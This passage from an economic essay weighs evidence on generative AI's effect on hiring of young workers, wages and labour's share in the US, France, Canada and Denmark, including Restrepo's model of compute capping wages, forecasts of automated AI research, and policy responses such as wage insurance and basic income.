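The most direct sign of AI's role comes from how people use it. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, classifies requests by whether the user hands over the task or works on it with the model. In occupations where handing over tasks was one standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations) more common, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. The association shrank steadily with age. Working with the model had no clear association with young people's employment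 and a small positive one for workers over 40. The data come from a single company's product and describe requests rather than what employers did with the results.

The main weakness is uncertainty about the size of the effect. From 2022 to 2024, the American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a gap of only 2.2 percent between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, with a margin of error that includes zero, compared with 13.2 percent in the ADP sample. ADP's clients are larger than the average employer, and its sample overrepresents exposed occupations. Government payroll records show a similar pattern by age and industry, so the direction of the effect seems more secure than the 19 percent estimate.

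### Other suspects

Economists have trouble separating ChatGPT's effect on jobs from other changes around the time it appeared. The Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates in March 2022, technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, and many offices had switched to remote work. Any of these could have hurt beginners in the same occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by adding characteristics of each occupation to a regression. The estimates below compare employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed and least exposed fifths of occupations.

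| What the regression holds constant | Difference, percentage points | Standard error |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap. The measure of sensitivity to rates comes mainly from industries that make goods, so it may miss part of the effect of higher rates on office work. But the timing also counts against this explanation, because rates stabilized and then fell while the gap widened from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026.

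Over-hiring in technology is also a weak explanation. *Avec l’essor de l’intelligence artificielle générative, l’investissement numérique tire davantage la croissance* (2026), from the French statistics office Insee, documents falling employment in computing in both France and the United States. But when the Stanford team left out computer occupations, the estimate hardly changed, and leaving out technology firms made it only slightly smaller.

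The role of remote work is still in dispute. Beginners may learn less from colleagues they seldom meet, which would make them less attractive to hire. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler examined 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job postings in four English-speaking economies. When they separated the effects of remote work and AI, the remote work effect remained and the AI effect largely disappeared, according to HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with payroll records and still found an effect of AI exposure. They suspect the difference comes from the data. Lambert and Schindler use professional profiles from social media and infer who is junior from the role, whereas ADP records age and who was on the payroll. Payroll records seem the better source for counting young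 people in work, although they cover only one country.

Controlling for education reduces the estimate the most, cutting the gap in half. With all three controls, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of about 3. The pandemic disrupted schools and universities, so recent graduates may be less prepared than earlier ones. But language models are good at the kind of written-down knowledge that colleges teach. If AI hurts graduates for that reason, controlling for education removes part of the effect being measured. Poor preparation among graduates can't easily explain the gap that the same team found in occupations with few graduates, where it extends to workers up to age 30.

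Money (2025) reported that researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution had traced changes in the workforce to before ChatGPT was widely used. The ADP records show such a trend. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed, because office workers could work from home. It has since fallen by about 30 points on the same measure. The first 13 points of the fall, complete by November 2022, reversed the pandemic gain. The other 17 came afterward, so a return to normal can't explain them. AI is a good candidate, though not the only one.

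### The same question in other countries

France has a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (Banque de France, October 2026), combines administrative records of hires and departures with a survey of firms' AI use. They had a language model rate occupations' exposure by the tasks it could do, allowing for expertise, physical presence and human contact. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the figures for people aged 21 to 29. Permanent hires fell by 28 percent between November 2022 and March 2026 in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed. Departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23 percent and 6 percent respectively.

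Those percentages nearly cancel out. An exposed occupation with 100 young employees that used to hire 20 people a year and lose 20 would now hire 14.4 and lose 15.4, shrinking by one person a year. Total employment would barely change, but someone leaving university would find more than a quarter of the openings gone. Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that reported intensive AI use and other firms. That makes it harder to attribute the fall in hiring to firms' own use of AI, though firms might also hire less because they expect to use it later.

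Canada is the best counterexample. Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, MoneySense reported in November 2026 in *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, from the news site Head Topics (2026). An earlier agency study, Mehdi and Frenette's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure.

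Royer and Tapp (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, report that the weakness in Canada's job market since early 2023 is concentrated among teenagers, with unemployment above 20 percent for ages 15 to 19 by mid-2026. Generative AI is unlikely to be the cause, because teenagers often work in restaurants and shops, and only 16.3 percent of workers in accommodation and food services used it. But an average over all young Canadians could hide a smaller effect on graduates, the group that stands out in the American and French figures.

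*Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026), from Örebro University in Sweden, attributes the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy, but finds that young people are losing ground within AI-related fields while employment of older workers rises.

Comparing firms or workers who use AI with those who don't is a more direct test than comparing occupations. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3 percent of their working time, but their earnings and hours did not change, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. The records ended in 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks alone. The survey also covered people who already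 had jobs, and experienced workers in the United States show no gap either, so the Danish and American results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest.

By contrast, Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini Maasoum studied records of 62 million American workers and found a difference between firms. As AI World reported, junior hiring slowed sharply from early 2023 at firms that had advertised for people to integrate AI, while senior employment kept growing. These firms may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring. For example, a company under pressure to cut costs might both buy AI and stop recruiting graduates.

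Layoffs are a poorer guide to AI's effect on jobs than hiring, because firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies they would have made anyway, as DG Trésor, the French treasury's economics department, noted. Still, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from California of more layoffs among college-educated workers in occupations exposed to AI, so the effect may not be limited to beginners.

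### Pay, and who gains

The best-known workplace study of generative AI, *Generative AI at Work* (2025) by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, seems to point the other way. It followed about 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company as the company gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. The least experienced and least skilled agents gained most, while the best agents became slightly faster but their quality slipped a little. The assistant had learned from the best agents' conversations and passed on their habits.

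Even if AI helps beginners most, whether employers want more of them depends on how much work there is. Suppose a support center has ten beginners who each resolve 20 problems a day and ten veterans who each resolve 30, for a total of 500. An AI assistant raises each beginner's output to 26 and leaves the veterans' unchanged, so the center can now handle 560. If customers still have only 500 problems, the veterans resolve 300 and eight beginners can manage the other 200, so the center can leave the next two vacancies unfilled. If better service brings in more customers, it may keep all ten beginners or hire an eleventh. Once software can settle simple complaints without an agent, it also takes over the work on which beginners used to learn.

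The 2025 study measured effects on people already hired, while the payroll study measures how many people get hired. Pay gaps could narrow among support agents while the gap between them and the people who weren't hired widens. Wage statistics for support agents would show only the narrowing, because they don't include a graduate who took a job in a café instead.

So far pay has moved much less than employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found little difference in the growth of base salaries by age or exposure. Because a firm that stops hiring low-paid beginners raises its average pay without giving anyone a raise, they also looked at people who stayed at the same firm. Among these workers, real pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, at all ages. Starting pay for young recruits had no obvious relation to exposure. Base salary excludes bonuses, commissions and company shares, which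 matter most in well-paid exposed occupations, so the data may miss some of the adjustment. Employers also tend to avoid cutting salaries and may find it easier to hire fewer people at the old rate.

British evidence suggests some pressure on wages. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, cites research in which the extra pay for AI-exposed tasks fell by 12 percent between 2017 and 2024. Extra pay of 10 percent, for example, would have shrunk to 8.8 percent. More than half of that period came before ChatGPT's release, so language models can explain at most part of the decline.

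This is hard to reconcile with the White House's expectation that AI would keep widening the gap between more- and less-educated workers. The college wage premium had already been growing more slowly in recent decades, and Chandar has attributed a sizable share of the slowdown to falling average skill among graduates. If AI now weakens demand for what graduates know, it could narrow the gap by holding down their pay rather than by raising other workers' pay.

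The critics' 2017 argument that productivity was growing too slowly for robots to be replacing many workers is also somewhat weaker now. US output per hour grew by more than 2 percent in 2024, over twice the average rate in the decade after 2005. But one good year can have many causes, and evidence from companies is modest. In a Banque de France survey from spring 2026, Genre and Parpais (2026) found that about two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees, in the industries covered, used generative AI. Of those users, 31 percent said they had already seen productivity gains, or about one in five of all firms covered.

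## Whether AI could replace most work, and what governments should do

The fall in hiring of beginners concerns AI that still needs people to direct it. The Executive Office of the President also considered, in a box headed "The End of Work?", what might happen if AI no longer needed human direction. Levers and assembly lines replaced human strength and speed, but people could still sell their judgment. AI might replicate judgment too, and the officials asked whether it would then complement many people at all. They called the scenario speculative, but a society that needed little labor would have to distribute income by some means other than pay.

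The officials took a less extreme idea, *superstar-biased* change, from Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee's book *The Second Machine Age* (2014). It rewards very few people, whereas skill-biased change rewards a large group, such as college graduates. This happens because a digital product costs almost nothing to copy and the best one can take most of the market. The owners of a tax program slightly better than its rivals might collect fees that used to go to thousands of accountants. Inequality could rise this way without mass unemployment, since the accountants might all find other work at lower pay.

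### How a machine's cost caps a wage

Some people go further and argue that AI could replace most work. In their view, AI would come to do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, including the new tasks that economic growth creates, so displaced workers couldn't move into those. Employers would then pay a person no more than the cost of a machine that does the same work, and most income would go to the machines' owners.

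The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, put this argument into mathematics. He defines *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) as the knowledge of how to do all economically valuable work with *compute*, or computing power, and assumes that compute keeps growing without limit. Let α be the compute it takes to replace an hour of someone's work, and A the value of what one more unit of compute can produce. In the long run, a worker who competes with machines earns

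wage = A × α

Suppose a chip takes five hours to do an hour of an accounts clerk's work and rents for $3 an hour. A company can get the work done for $15, so it won't pay a clerk more than that. If better software cuts the chip time to four hours and the rent falls to $2.50, the most it will pay drops to $10. The clerk is still worth hiring at that wage, because each hour of the clerk's work frees four hours of chip time for something else. In Restrepo's model, the price of compute eventually settles above zero, and so does the wage.

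The labor share has no such floor. Suppose 100 clerks at $10 an hour account for $1,000 of output an hour and the chips account for another $1,000, so labor's share is 50 percent. With ten times as many chips, each clerk still earns $10 an hour, but total output rises to $11,000 and labor's share falls to 9 percent.

Restrepo even finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If they were lower, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce and earn their old pay. This is much less bleak than OpenAI's 2016 prediction of a permanently unemployable majority, but the guarantee has limits. It covers the sum of wages, so some workers can lose heavily. It also compares AGI with an economy that has no compute, so total wages could fall below today's level without contradicting it. And the people in the zone would need land and energy, and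 AI companies might outbid them for both. Restrepo replies that the combined income from labor, land and other scarce resources would still rise, because "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But land ownership is much less evenly distributed than the ability to work.

His figures also suggest how far off this world could be. He cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain and about 10²¹ for all existing computers, which makes the computers equivalent to 1,000 to 100,000 brains. The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers. If replacing each one took a brain's worth of compute, total compute would have to grow at least 35,000-fold to match them, and labor's share in the model would then still be about half. Compute grew about a thousandfold between 2007 and 2023, and at that pace matching the workforce would take 24 to 35 years. It could happen much sooner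 if software that does a clerk's job needs far less than a brain's worth of compute, as it may.

### Where the argument could fail

Economists often answer with David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which holds that a country gains from trade even with a neighbor that makes everything more efficiently. Suppose an AI drafts contracts 100 times as fast as a person but settles complaints only twice as fast. Each hour it spends on complaints means many fewer contracts, so its owner would rather pay a person to handle complaints. This works while compute is scarce. As compute grows, contracts become plentiful while the number of people limits how many complaints get settled, and eventually it becomes profitable to use machines for complaints too. Restrepo points out that in Ricardo's theory a large enough country makes both goods instead of specializing and sets their relative price,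 so comparative advantage can keep people in work but can't keep their pay rising.

A task protects workers better if all the others depend on it, but only until machines can do it too. Suppose a clerk has ten equally long tasks and software instantly does nine of them. The clerk can then get through ten times as much work, and an hour on the remaining task becomes far more valuable, provided customers want that much more. Restrepo calls work a *bottleneck* if the economy can't keep growing unless it gets more of that work or pays ever more for it. His examples are energy, science and delivery. In his model, people earn a premium for bottleneck work that machines can't yet do, and lose it when machines can do the last of those people's tasks.

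How suddenly workers lose out depends on what was limiting automation. If companies know how to automate a task but lack the compute, they do it gradually, and total wages rise as they do. If they have spare compute and lack only the method, a breakthrough lets them automate the task immediately, and pay can drop suddenly, as OpenAI feared in 2016.

Restrepo assumes that machines can do the new tasks too, because his list of work includes everything valuable. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh leave that question open in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines can do increasingly complex ones over time. If there is no limit to how complex tasks can be, and enough of the work is very complex, people always have something to do and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do, machines reach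 it and wages collapse. The long history of new occupations fits the first case, but past machines couldn't learn the new work as quickly as people could.

The demand for human service seems to me the most serious problem for Restrepo's conclusion about the labor share. He argues that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist when they could have an AI equal to a team of the world's best, available at any hour. Many patients probably wouldn't, because they want to get better. But people who go to a concert or a football match often want to see a person perform, and more compute can't provide that. Restrepo expects people to keep doing such work, but argues that there is still a limit to what it can pay. If households always spent a tenth of their income on services they would accept only from people, and that money went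 to the performers, labor's share could not fall below about a tenth however much compute there was. That tenth might still not be enough to support most of the population.

One objection is that AI will be adopted slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, that AI is transformative in the way electricity was, and that its use in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention. A hospital that could buy a reliable diagnostic program still has to test it, settle who is liable for mistakes and reorganize its staff. Such delays postpone the cap on wages but don't remove it, because they don't lower the eventual cost of a human worker relative to a machine. They would, however, let retirements absorb more of the loss.

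### Labor's share so far

The White House found that labor's share of US income began to fall around 2000, as corporate profits rose, and had recovered only slightly from a record low by 2016. In the third quarter of 2025, workers in nonfarm businesses received 53.8 percent of output, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the lowest share since its records began in 1947. Labor's share is moving in the direction Restrepo predicts, but the decline began two decades before ChatGPT, so it must have other causes as well.

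The owners who receive the rest could be millions of pension savers or a handful of founders. In *Dylan Patel*, an interview with the chip analyst, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) summarized a forecast that Anthropic and OpenAI would control most of the world's usable compute within a few years, because they earn more from each chip and can outbid everyone else. Such control would bear on Finlayson's and Bollinger's worry in 2016 about who would make the decisions once owners no longer needed workers. Ownership of the profits is a separate question, since both companies have outside investors.

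### The dispute over pace

Forecasters disagree mainly about whether AI will soon automate AI research, which could speed up everything else. In September, OpenAI (2026) announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. In a November update of the same title, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents had completed, unaided, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding jobs for inference, the running of finished models.

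Doubling in seven months is fast, but people still have to notice the failures. An agent with a 46 percent success rate would complete two such tasks in a row only about 21 percent of the time if successes were independent. OpenAI itself expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity, because research has many other bottlenecks.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind because of AI's results in mathematics, especially the solution of a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Critics point out that AI is better at settling well-defined questions than at finding fruitful new ones. Patel replies that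 this matters less in AI research, where researchers mostly want to know whether a new training method works and can find out by trying it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect capabilities to improve quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. They also think the pace of change will depend more on people and organizations than on capability. For example, AI may find a drug quickly, but clinical trials still take years. They want to know how to make testing faster, rather than treating such delays as fixed.

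The two sides disagree less about present systems than their forecasts suggest. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) called it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic abilities to learn on the job. His forecast for 2030 depends on automated research supplying those abilities.

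*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion published on November 27, centered on the same step. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50 percent. Kokotajlo expects AI to keep finding much better ways to use roughly the same chips, with each improvement speeding up the next. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence for such a long chain of improvements. Restrepo's model has no explosion, partly because it assumes that the compute needed for each task eventually stops falling.

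Even Erdil, the more cautious forecaster in this debate, has a median date of 2040 for full automation, which is within the working lives of most of today's workers.

### The 2016 proposals and their fate

The White House wrote its proposals for a less drastic change, in which displaced workers could find other jobs with some help. It grouped the proposals into three strategies.

| Strategy | Main numbers | What became of it |
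| --- | --- | --- |
| Invest in AI | No spending target | Private investment grew far beyond federal research funding |
| Educate and train | Job-training funds raised from $3 billion to $18 billion a year | Congress did not approve the increase |
| Aid and empower workers | 26 weeks of unemployment benefit in every state; up to half of lost wages replaced | Congress made neither a permanent national program |

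Unemployment benefits became far more generous during the pandemic, but the extensions ended in September 2021, and several states still pay for fewer than 26 weeks.

The training proposal was large by American standards. The main federal program trained about 175,000 people a year, and the extra $15 billion would have paid for another 2.5 million at $6,000 each. If the 47 percent estimate had come true over 20 years, about 3.2 million people a year would have needed new work, compared with about 600,000 under the 9 percent estimate. The sixfold increase was therefore more than enough for the White House's 9 percent scenario but too small for its 47 percent scenario. It would have trained fewer people if some needed more than $6,000 of training.

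The officials also wanted to tax capital more heavily, with a top rate of 28 percent on capital gains and dividends, because a shift of income from labor to capital would mostly benefit the rich. Congress instead cut the corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 percent in 2017.

### Wage insurance

*Wage insurance* replaces part of the pay that displaced workers lose when they take a worse-paid job. The White House reported that displaced workers with more than 20 years in their old job earned nearly a quarter less in the new one. Under the Obama proposal, the government would pay half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years. A trucker who earned $50,000 a year and could find only a warehouse job at $40,000 would get $5,000 a year. Wage insurance rewards a quick return to work because it starts when someone takes a new job, which is when unemployment benefit stops.

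The United States already had a small wage insurance program for workers aged 50 and over who lost jobs to foreign trade. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared people just above and below the age limit, who should otherwise be much alike. Those eligible returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, mostly because they spent less time without a job. The researchers estimated that the program paid for itself through extra taxes and lower unemployment benefits. This is good evidence that wage insurance helps workers around 50 in ordinary labor markets. The Labor Department stopped admitting new groups of workers in July 2022, when the program's authorization ran out.

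Wage insurance would help little with the pattern in recent American data, because graduates who haven't been hired have no previous wage to insure. It also helps only workers who can find another job. If machines lowered pay in most occupations at once, the government would be compensating almost everyone, and the payments would end after two years while wages stayed low.

### Basic income

Jason Furman, the White House's chief economist, opposed replacing existing benefits with a basic income, which he argued was premised on "giving up on the possibility of workers' remaining employed". He didn't expect automation to make most people unemployable. He worried instead that workers would lack the skills for the good new jobs or fail to find them, and he thought training and job-search help addressed this more directly than a basic income.

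Advocates of cash payments, such as the former union leader Andy Stern, answer that training won't help if machines also take the jobs people train for. Cash also reaches people without requiring anyone to prove that AI caused their loss, and a government could add it to programs such as Medicaid instead of replacing them. Keeping those programs would avoid much of Furman's objection but cost more. Paying $1,000 a month to about 260 million American adults would cost $3.1 trillion a year, more than two-fifths of federal spending in 2025.

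The largest recent American test came from OpenResearch, a nonprofit that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped fund. For three years, it gave 1,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month with no conditions, and gave a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. It assigned people to the two groups at random. In a 2024 working paper, Eva Vivalt and colleagues found that the larger payment reduced the share of people in the labor force by about 2 percentage points and working time by about 1.3 hours a week. Recipients' annual income, excluding the payments, was about $1,500 lower than the comparison group's. Recipients had more leisure time but did not move into better jobs.

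Most recipients kept working, which counts against the fear that cash makes people quit. The trial gives less support to the hope that cash helps people into better careers. It also can't settle what a basic income would do after mass automation, because recipients knew the money would end after three years, jobs were still available, and nobody had to pay higher taxes to finance the scheme.

If Restrepo is right, taxes on wages could not finance it for long either. He suggests distributing the income from compute through a universal payment, or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing its returns. With public ownership, the payment would grow with the economy even if wages stopped growing, much as GoodAI had proposed to OSTP. Governments would have to acquire the chips or shares in them, which would be cheapest before the returns arrived.

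### Newer American proposals

Proposals in Washington in 2025 divided along similar lines. President Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July, favored skills, calling for rapid retraining and a research hub in the Labor Department to study AI's effects on workers. In October Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 32-hour week without loss of pay and a "robot tax" on companies that replace workers. The tax would raise the same attribution problem as Flahive's tax on AI companies.

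A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department the layoffs they made and the positions they left unfilled because of AI. These reports could supply the kind of statistic that Mallah's 2016 plan for support programs lacked. The count of unfilled positions might be more useful than the count of layoffs, since American employers have so far cut back on hiring beginners more than they have dismissed staff. But both counts would rely on companies' own accounts of what AI caused, which have not always been reliable for layoffs.
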